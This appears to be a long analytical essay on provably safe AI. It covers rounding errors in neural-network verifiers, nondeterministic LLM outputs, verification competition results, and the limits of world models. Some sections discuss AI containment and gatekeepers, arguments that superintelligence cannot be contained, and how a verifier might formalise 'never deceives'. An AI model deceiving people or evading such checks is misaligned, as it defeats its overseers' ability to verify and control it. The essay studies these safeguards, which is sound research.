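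Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes conclusions about a model "completely irrelevant". The criticism is fair if the proof covers only real numbers, but such a proof can be useful when combined with a bound on how far the computer's results can differ from the exact ones.

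### One prompt, 80 answers

Rounding can also make an AI system give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion parameters. The model was set to always choose the most probable *token* (a word or part of a word), so the answers should have been the same. Instead, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

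All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause was the number of other requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the chips divide up long sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

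In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far one such difference spreads by giving 350 requests to a smaller model one at a time, then repeating them on a busy server. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. Batching is one cause of such differences. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter a model's answers, and models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive.

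This variation matters for any argument that relies on running a copy of an agent to predict what the agent will do. Even if the copy proposes a safe plan on a quiet server, the agent may propose a different one on a busy server. A gatekeeper avoids this problem because it checks the plan the agent submits.

### How errors build up

An agent that runs for a long time keeps using the results of old calculations in new ones, so an early error can grow or fade. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most 0.001 and multiplies the existing error by a factor a. If E<sub>n</sub> is the largest possible error after n steps, then

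E<sub>n+1</sub> = aE<sub>n</sub> + 0.001.

Starting from no error, and if a is not 1, this gives

E<sub>n</sub> = 0.001 × (a<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(a − 1).

| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | Just under 0.01 | Just under 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.2 | 138 |

A tank that loses a tenth of its water at each step has a factor of 0.9. If the controller's estimate of the level is 1 unit too high, it will be only 0.9 units too high after the next step, because the controller also overestimates the loss. The error never exceeds 0.01, however long the controller runs. A pole balanced on its end behaves in the opposite way, because a small tilt makes it fall faster, which increases the tilt.

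Greater precision helps little when errors grow at each step. With a growth factor of 1.1, making each new error a thousand times smaller only delays the bound from reaching 138 until about step 173, instead of step 100. Measuring more often works better. Even with errors of the original size, a new reading every 10 steps keeps the bound from exceeding 0.016 plus 2.6 times the sensor's error. The loss of Tětek and colleagues' ε-optimizer can also grow, by a factor of about 1.11 at each step when the discount factor is 0.9. That agent has no equivalent of a sensor reading unless someone outside it can notice and correct the loss.

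### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 95 are less than 0.00001 apart, so setting the tank's controller to stay below 94.99 instead of 95 leaves room for more than 2,000 rounding errors and makes almost no difference to the town.

For a neural network, nobody can choose a margin by guesswork. Jia and Rinard warn against assuming that a network is robust to changes of 0.09999 because an unsound verifier has approved it for 0.1, since the verifier's error might be much larger than the difference. Murray calculates the margin instead:

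1. Find a number L such that, in exact arithmetic, a change of size r can reduce the leading answer's advantage over its rivals by at most L × r.
2. Calculate D, a limit on how much rounding could add to this, for every input within distance r.
3. Certify the answer only if its advantage is greater than L × r + D.

With an advantage of 2, L = 5 and r = 0.3, the answer passes if D is below 0.5. In the altered networks, D would be very large, so the check would fail. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false.

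Some sound certificates fail too. Murray found that few were lost for most of the networks. More were lost for the network trained on photographs, but measuring its rounding errors before deployment recovered most of them. Checking an image took milliseconds. The method covers fairly simple networks. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

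*Outward rounding* replaces each number with a range. The computer rounds the bottom of the range down and the top up, so the range always contains the exact answer. In the earlier example, −100,000,000 + 1 becomes the range from −100,000,000 to −99,999,992. Adding 100,000,000 gives a range from 0 to 8, an overapproximation that includes the correct answer of 1.

But ranges can widen at every operation until they are useless. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, an existing tool that also allows for rounding. In its standard form, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in the comparison.

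Zombori and colleagues point out that if the order of addition can vary, a verifier has to cover every possible order. A standard formula does this for a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 0.00000006 times their total, ignoring minus signs. For the three numbers in the example, the limit is about 24, which covers both 0 and 1 but is large compared with an answer of 1. The formula is much more useful when large numbers do not cancel.

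Whole numbers avoid the problem because they give the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the computer's memory. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and signals to multiples of fixed amounts, so that the computer can remove any error by rounding to the nearest permitted value. But developers must then train the network to work with coarser numbers, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about making such networks robust.

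A fixed order of addition ensures that the same input always gives the same output. When Thinking Machines used one, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

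The slowdown can be larger when only a few users need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang slowed from 931 tokens a second to about 415 for everyone. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. It releases only the tokens that match and regenerates the rest. More than half of the requests needed no regeneration. *CoRun* (2026) describes an alternative that pads every batch to a standard shape, which suits servers where every request must be repeatable.

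Changes to the software must also preserve repeatability. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) proposes that developers accept new AI-written code for graphics chips only if its results do not depend on the batch. Even then, outputs match exactly only if the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, since a fixed order of addition could turn a correct answer of 1 into 0 every time. Fixing the order therefore makes a proof about rounding easier but does not remove the need for one.

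The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will actually run, including its rounding. This is difficult with existing tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural network code. In the simplest configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo wrongly approved 10 programs, the most dangerous kind of mistake.

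Even when the source code has been verified, the compiler may merge or reorder operations as it translates the code for a particular chip, which can change how results are rounded. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that researchers have concentrated on faster verification algorithms and neglected what programming-language research could contribute. One such contribution would be a compiler that provably preserved rounding, though it would rule out some of the shortcuts that make networks fast.

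### What nobody can yet bound

For a fixed calculation in a known number format, engineers can calculate an upper bound on the rounding error. They can also bound its growth over many steps if they can prove that each step amplifies it by no more than a certain factor. The bound may be too loose to be useful, but the method for finding it is well understood.

A limit on the error in a language model's calculations doesn't limit the consequences of that error. Rounding might change the probability of each token by less than a millionth and still decide whether the model writes "open the valve" or "close the valve". Rounding can't change the choice if the leading token's advantage is larger than the rounding error could be, but otherwise it could lead the model to write a different instruction.

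Errors of judgement are even harder to deal with. Tětek and colleagues calculate what follows from a given ε, but a designer first has to show that the agent's choices, beliefs or goals are that accurate. The result that an agent loses at most 2e when its value estimates are wrong by up to e holds only if the estimates are that accurate for every policy and every possible history. Testing can measure the average error in situations somebody thought to try, but no known method establishes a limit on a large neural network's error in every situation it might meet, including those it creates by changing itself.

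## Whether the agent's own program can be verified

A trained neural network is hard to prove safe mainly because it is so large and because there is no precise requirement to prove. Some critics argue that logic makes it impossible to prove an agent's whole program safe, but logic rules out only a method that works for every program.

### No test works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to any property of what a program does, such as "never causes a flood", provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

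In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting argument to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will do harm. Given any program Q, an engineer could write this one:

*Run Q in isolation. When it stops, flood the town.*

The new program does harm only if Q stops, so the procedure would also determine whether Q stops. By Turing's theorem, no procedure can do this for every Q. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle.

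That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The argument shows that every checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, about some programs. A checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe will reject some harmless programs, as Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers do, but it never has to accept a harmful one.

The halting problem doesn't arise for a single run of a typical trained network, which performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. A computer could in principle try every input the network can receive, but this would take impractically long.

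### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

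Consider a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and this program:

*Ask A whether this program always stops. If A says yes, run for ever. Otherwise, stop.*

If A answered yes, the program would run forever and A would have made a false claim. If A is safe, it therefore never answers yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops. A can't give that answer, so A is not an AGI. This version assumes that A always finishes and never acts at random, but the full proof needs neither assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for deciding whether a route exists through a network of points.

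The theorem is correct, but it doesn't use its terms in their usual senses. It defines "safe" only by what a system claims. A system that never made a false claim would meet that definition even if it flooded the town, and a controller that always kept the tank within its limit could fail it by being wrong about which programs stop. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out behavioural invariance in an agent.

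The definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single puzzle designed to defeat it, and people would fail it too. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim, and a program is written to run for ever if she says it will stop, and to stop otherwise. She can't correctly say that it will stop, but anyone else who trusts her can work out that it does.

The person outdoes A only by assuming that A is safe. A can also prove that *if* A is safe, the program stops. But if A assumed its own safety, it would conclude that the program stops, say so, and be wrong. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent can't prove that its own proofs are reliable. A second AI system that trusted A could answer the question easily. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions of the three qualities may be compatible and still useful in practice.

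### Building programs to be verifiable

In response to arguments from the halting problem, Omohundro argues that designers can build a system from the start so that they can prove it safe, without needing a way to verify arbitrary programs. The tank's original controller was easy to verify because it followed a short rule, and programmers who write for eBPF keep to forms that its verifier can check.

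This is a good answer to the halting argument, but it limits what designers can build. The limits may be minor for ordinary software, such as giving every loop a maximum number of passes. They are much more severe for AI, because the most capable systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody chose their weights with a proof in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily.

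Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for some of the best image classifiers of this type. One labelled 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, labelled only 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to such changes for 35%. Networks trained without regard to verification label well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

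Verifying an agent's design also doesn't reveal faults in other people's systems. Designers might prove that an agent sends only valid requests to another company's database, but if some sequence of valid requests triggers an unknown bug there, the agent could still cause harm, and no proof about the agent's program alone would rule this out.

### Bounds and cases

Researchers can verify some networks that weren't designed to be verified. The easiest to analyse use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *bound propagation*, a verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer.

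Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each unit outputs between 0 and 0.5. The verifier therefore calculates that y is at most 1. This bound is correct but looser than necessary. The first unit outputs 0.5 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0, so they can't both output 0.5 at once.

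The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem at 0.5:

- If x is at most 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x − 0.5, which is also at most 0.5.

So y is never more than 0.5. Each case specifies which units are active, so the verifier can treat the network as a simple linear formula.

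A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never above 0.5x, and ReLU(0.5 − x) is never above 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 0.5 on the sum. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, relies on such bounds and splits the problem when they are too loose.

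Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that complete verifiers scale poorly to large networks and that incomplete ones scale better.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Suppose a network has n inputs, each with its own pair of units like the one above, and adds up the n results. The largest possible output is n/2. With simple ranges, each pair that the verifier has not split adds 1 to the bound instead of 0.5. The verifier therefore can't prove the limit of n/2 until it has split on every input, which produces 2<sup>n</sup> cases, or more than a billion for 30 inputs.

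A better verifier can handle this particular network easily, because sloping lines give n/2 immediately. Sloping lines are not enough when further units link the inputs. Consider a logic puzzle that asks for a true or false value for each of n variables, subject to rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Let each variable have an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the example rule is broken and 0 if it holds. Every other three-part rule has a similar unit.

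The output is the sum of the n pairs minus one such unit for each rule. It can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every rule holds. Proving that the output always stays below n/2 is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Sloping lines can't prove this on their own. When every input is 0.5, the rule units subtract nothing and the lines still allow a total of n/2, so the verifier has to split again.

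In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a stated property is *NP-complete*. A proposed violation is quick to check by running the network on the input in question. But a fast method for finding violations in every such network could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows of one.

This also limits the advantage of checking a proof over finding one. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, every logic puzzle without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that such short proofs always exist. So some true properties probably have only proofs that are too long to check, even if an AI supplied them.

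*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that randomly changing the weights of the hardest networks doesn't make them easy to verify, so the difficulty doesn't seem to depend on finely tuned weights.

Other results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve these logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to study how hard it is to determine whether a ReLU network can ever output a positive number. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, whose description takes N bits, a known method needs roughly N<sup>(ℓ−1)d</sup> steps. If the hypothesis is true, no method can have an exponent that grows much more slowly than the square of ℓ + d.

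In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Lean checked the proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms that the theorem checked in Lean correctly states the intended result, with a weaker time bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. These lower bounds relied on the hypothesis, so they are no longer supported, but the NP-completeness result didn't depend on it and still stands. The refutation doesn't make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

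### What verifiers can do now

In the July 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, involving 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on some of the problem sets show how much the networks and properties varied:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
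|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | An invariant holds in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classify small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
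| Classify large photographs | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have improved a lot. Early attempts to verify these properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

The safety certificates come closest to behavioural invariance, because the verifier has to prove an invariant, as in the water tank example. But the systems in these problems have only two to six variables, and their networks are tiny.

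The 94% depends on which problems the organisers accepted, so it doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in general. Some of the 18 problems for the network with 138 million parameters allow changes to only a single pixel, which makes the result less impressive than the network's size suggests. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of another 60 problems, which their designer chose to cover a wide range of difficulty.

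Verification can still succeed in practice when its worst case is exponential. Four tools solved every puzzle in a set of 100 logic puzzles turned into ReLU networks, even though the largest had 100 variables and therefore about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

A tool can also report a false proof, which may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of the transformer problems had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that declared every property proved could have scored 100%. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, compared with 123 for the overall winner. ACT may have found a better method, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other problems, so somebody should check these proofs independently.

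The runner-up was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. An AI-written verifier would suit proof-carrying code well if it supplied a proof that a small, trusted program could check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, although Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. Without one, users have to trust the entire verifier, including its handling of rounding errors.

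### From small changes to "never deceives"

According to Dolcetti and colleagues, new language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The transformers in the table have at most 76,000, and only two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component with another to make them easier to verify. The model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman is about three million times larger.

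*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, still produces the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, there were no false certificates in 450 test cases, which also included a smaller model. However, for one size of change, the larger factor reduced the share of cases certified from 54% to 40%. This is useful evidence, but it isn't a proof, because the factor was chosen for passing tests.

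Even a perfect verifier for large models would need a suitable property to verify. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recent work on certifying transformers has focused on resistance to adversarial changes. This usually means proving *local robustness*, which covers only inputs very close to one example.

Such a proof covers far more images than any test could. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. If each may rise or fall by one level, a single proof covers about 10<sup>1,466</sup> images. But there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible images of that size. Most are noise, but the rest include other photographs of the same object, which the proof does not cover. The proof also relies on a person to supply the correct label.

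The requirement "this AI never deceives anyone" would have to hold in every conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and few of them closely resemble any text that researchers have examined.

There is no agreed mathematical definition of deception either. One possible definition is that an AI deceives when it asserts something it represents internally as false in order to make a person believe it. To use this definition, a verifier would need a formula for what a text asserts, a way to read the network's beliefs from its internal numbers, and a test of the AI's purpose in making the assertion. The definition would still not cover an AI that misleads people by leaving out an important fact. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that properties of models that generate text or images are harder to identify and formalise than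 those of classifiers.

One set of problems in the competition tested a precise substitute on two small classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises certain medical questions. Researchers reworded each question in many ways, and a language model turned each version into a list of numbers. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

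A counterexample might be a point in the box that matches no real sentence, and a new wording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even if the classifier recognises every question about whether the chatbot is human, the chatbot might still lie when it answers.

Dolcetti and colleagues point out that developers need to verify a model only once unless it changes, but an agent that keeps learning changes all the time. To establish behavioural invariance, developers would need a new proof after every update, or a proof that covers every permitted update in advance, like Gordon's proofs about changes to plans. A single training step is much harder to analyse than deleting one action from a plan, because it usually changes nearly all of a network's weights slightly.

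### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers understand the algorithm a network has learned, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every input.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate small transformers were at the task they were trained for, picking the largest number in a short list. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them would give its exact accuracy, but this becomes infeasible for longer lists.

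A simplified example shows how understanding helps. Suppose the network gives each number a score, and divides its attention in proportion to e raised to that score. Researchers discover that the score always rises by at least 3 from one number to the next. Each of the other three numbers then gets at most e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, as much attention as the largest. So the largest number gets at least

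1/(1 + 3e<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 0.87

of the attention, whatever the list. If some numbers are tied for largest, they get even more between them.

Suppose that full attention to a number puts its score at least 10 points above any other number's, and that attention to a different number can put a wrong answer at most 20 points above the correct one. The correct answer then scores at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 20 = 6.1 points higher than any other. Researchers can establish these limits by checking about 8,000 scores and comparisons instead of 16.8 million lists.

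If the researchers' limits are too loose, the proof fails even when the network always answers correctly. If they could show only that the other numbers favour a rival by at most 100 points, the calculation would give 8.7 − 13 = −4.3, which proves nothing.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how a network works, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty came from small parts of the calculation with no apparent pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which the errors from these parts all add up, even if they mostly cancel in practice. Large models have many more places where such errors can accumulate.

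These proofs also guarantee only average accuracy across all possible inputs, which is weaker than guaranteeing safety. A proof that a network picks the largest number at least 95% of the time would still allow mistakes on more than 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and an adversary could choose one of those lists.

### Turning networks into ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro would rather not verify large networks at all. They argue that neural networks are powerful mainly because they are good at learning. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can improve it in many small steps, which isn't possible when searching through all possible Python programs. Once trained, however, the network is only one way of carrying out a calculation, and they expect that ordinary software could do the same work just as efficiently.

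They describe two ways to obtain that software. An AI could write down what it has learned as code, much as a physicist writes down a formula for how objects fall. Or a second AI could use interpretability to work out the first one's algorithm from its weights. Either way, the AI would also have to prove that the code meets a specification. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes the related approach of looking for correspondences between transformers and automata, which are simple machines that move between states according to fixed rules.

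An advantage of this plan is that nobody has to trust the translation. If the second AI misunderstands the network, the code may perform badly, but it will still meet its specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest testing such methods by training a network on examples from a known sorting program, then trying to recover a sorting algorithm from the network. Sorting is a favourable case because good sorting programs are short and the specification is simple. The output must contain the same items as the input, in the right order. Recognising a pedestrian in a photograph is much harder to specify, and nobody knows whether a short program could do it well.

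Converting a network into code doesn't make it easier to verify unless the conversion reveals a simpler structure. A programmer could write out every addition and multiplication in a network as a very long Python program. Proving anything about that program would be as hard as proving it about the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro support their optimism about performance by noting that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between a few known points. This is weak evidence about language or vision, where no conventional software comes close to the best networks.

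In the 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that the share of an AI's knowledge that it can turn into code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. But the amount an AI can't turn into code might grow too. If an AI knows 100 times as much as its predecessor, and the share it can write down rises from 10% to 50%, the amount it can't write down grows more than fiftyfold. Developers would then have a strong incentive to keep using the network.

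The plan might also come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code. A separate AI that specialises in interpretability might manage it sooner, but recovering a sorting algorithm would be a much smaller task than recovering everything a language model knows.

Developers could use verified code wherever they can write a precise specification and networks for the rest. For example, a network could estimate the tank's water level from camera images, and verified code could use the estimate to control the pump. The proof would hold only if the estimate stayed within a known distance of the real level.

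## Where the proof meets the physical world

A proof about a pump controller applies only to a description of the pump, the sensor and the water. Critics of provably safe AI call such proofs brittle because the equipment can differ from its description while the proof remains valid.

### A jammed sensor

The tank's original controller pumps only when the sensor shows 90 or less, and its proof assumed an exact sensor. Suppose the sensor jams at 88 while nobody is drawing water. The controller keeps reading 88 and adds 5 units at every step, so the level rises from 88 to 93 and then to 98.

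Engineers could fit a second sensor and have the controller use the higher reading. The new proof would assume only that at least one sensor works. If each sensor jams on one night in 1,000, independently of the other, both jam on one night in a million. But a hard frost might jam both at once. If that happens on one night in ten years, it is about 270 times as likely as two independent failures on the same night. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that the failure rates of redundant parts multiply only if the failures are independent.

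### One in a billion plus one in a hundred

The risk that remains after a proof has a simple upper bound. Let H be the event that harm occurs, and let M be the event that the world behaves as the model allows. Harm occurs either when the model is right or when it is wrong, so

P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M) ≤ P(H | M) + P(not M).

The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm if the model is right, plus the probability that the model is wrong.

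Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a flood is one in a billion if the model is right, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is wrong. The overall chance of a flood is then at most 0.010000001, or about one in a hundred. Proving a chance a thousand times smaller than one in a billion would hardly change this limit, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would almost halve it.

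The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Unexpected rain does no damage if the tank is nearly empty. If one modelling mistake in 50 leads to a flood, the risk is about one in 5,000. An adversary makes this less reassuring, since it would look for the mistakes that cause floods.

Engineers have to estimate the figure of one in a hundred from tests, past failures and their own judgement, because the proof can't supply it. The overall guarantee is therefore partly empirical. The proof may still be worth having. If an unproved controller had a 5% chance of causing a flood even under the conditions in the model, the proof would lower the bound on the chance of a flood from about 6% to about 1%.

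### What engineers have proved about real machines

Some critics doubt that anyone will soon prove anything stronger than this about a machine in the physical world. Nobody has proved that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make smallpox, although such proofs would be extremely valuable even without any threat from AI.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults. The check did not cover the parachute, the Martian wind or the chance of a broken transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

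Engineers can verify that a self-driving car's planner never chooses a path that crosses a pedestrian's predicted path, but the pedestrian may move differently, or the cameras may miss them. Researchers have also proved properties of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Those proofs assume that the aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults.

In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. How hard it is to prove that a ship won't lose power depends on how closely one models the ship. On a circuit diagram, the power supply never fails, so the proof is trivial. A model of every atom in the generator would be far too large to use. Any practical model has to list the ways the power might fail, and the list may be incomplete.

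Supporters reply that they don't need a proof that nothing ever breaks. They would limit the probability of each failure and design the surroundings to reduce the damage, for instance with stronger bridge piers, tugboats, or an anchor that drops when the power fails. This is reasonable, but it is also ordinary safety engineering. A proof could show that the anchor is designed to drop when the power fails, but not that the crew had maintained the release mechanism.

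### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, which are easy to confuse. A proof can connect the program to the specification, but somebody still has to show that the specification captures the right properties and that the program's surroundings behave as expected. Hatfield-Dodds therefore objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because the designers now have to convince people that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly.

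However, moving the problem from the AI to a model of its environment can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Someone who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still check that its moves are legal. Similarly, a model of a power grid might be much easier to understand than the AI that runs it. This has to be checked for each use. The physics of a water tank is simpler than a large neural network, but the behaviour of a city's population probably isn't.

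Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator who reads that the drain removes at least 2 units per step can send somebody to measure it. A developer who relies on tests also assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, but may never write that assumption down.

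Their next step is less convincing. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method either. But people often establish that something is acceptably safe without an adequate model of how it works. A clinical trial can show that a drug rarely causes serious harm even if nobody knows how the drug acts. Such evidence is weaker than a guarantee and would be poor protection against an adversary, but it is still useful.

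They also argue that a dangerous AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the relevant parts of the world are possible. However, an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. A burglar can know that one window is open without knowing whether the others are. The AI's model of the world might also be as hard for people to understand as the AI itself.

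### Learned models and the laws of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. A model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved to be a sound simplification of the basic laws of physics ranks higher still. The top grade needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The theorem about compressing and decompressing a file comes close to this, since it concerns only the program.

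Trained simulators are improving quickly, but good predictions are not enough for a safety proof. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what usually happens from predicting what would happen if someone changed the conditions. Suppose the tank's operators have always switched the pump off during storms, so their records show the level falling whenever it rains, because the drain keeps running. A simulator trained on those records would match them very accurately, but it might wrongly predict that rain lowers the level. An AI that relied on it might choose a storm as the safest time to pump.

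The known laws of physics appear to hold very accurately in everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also requiring that the system never leave the range in which those laws are known to work. But knowing the correct laws may not give a modeller a usable model. Engineers rarely calculate the behaviour of a pump or an engine from fundamental physics. They use approximations suited to the task and check them by experiment. Even the freezing of water is hard to predict from the behaviour of elementary particles without experiments to guide the approximations.

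### Rough models that leave nothing out

Critics use the human body to show how hard it can be to build an accurate model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. The cell contained about 2 billion atoms. A person has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a harmful virus might take years to appear.

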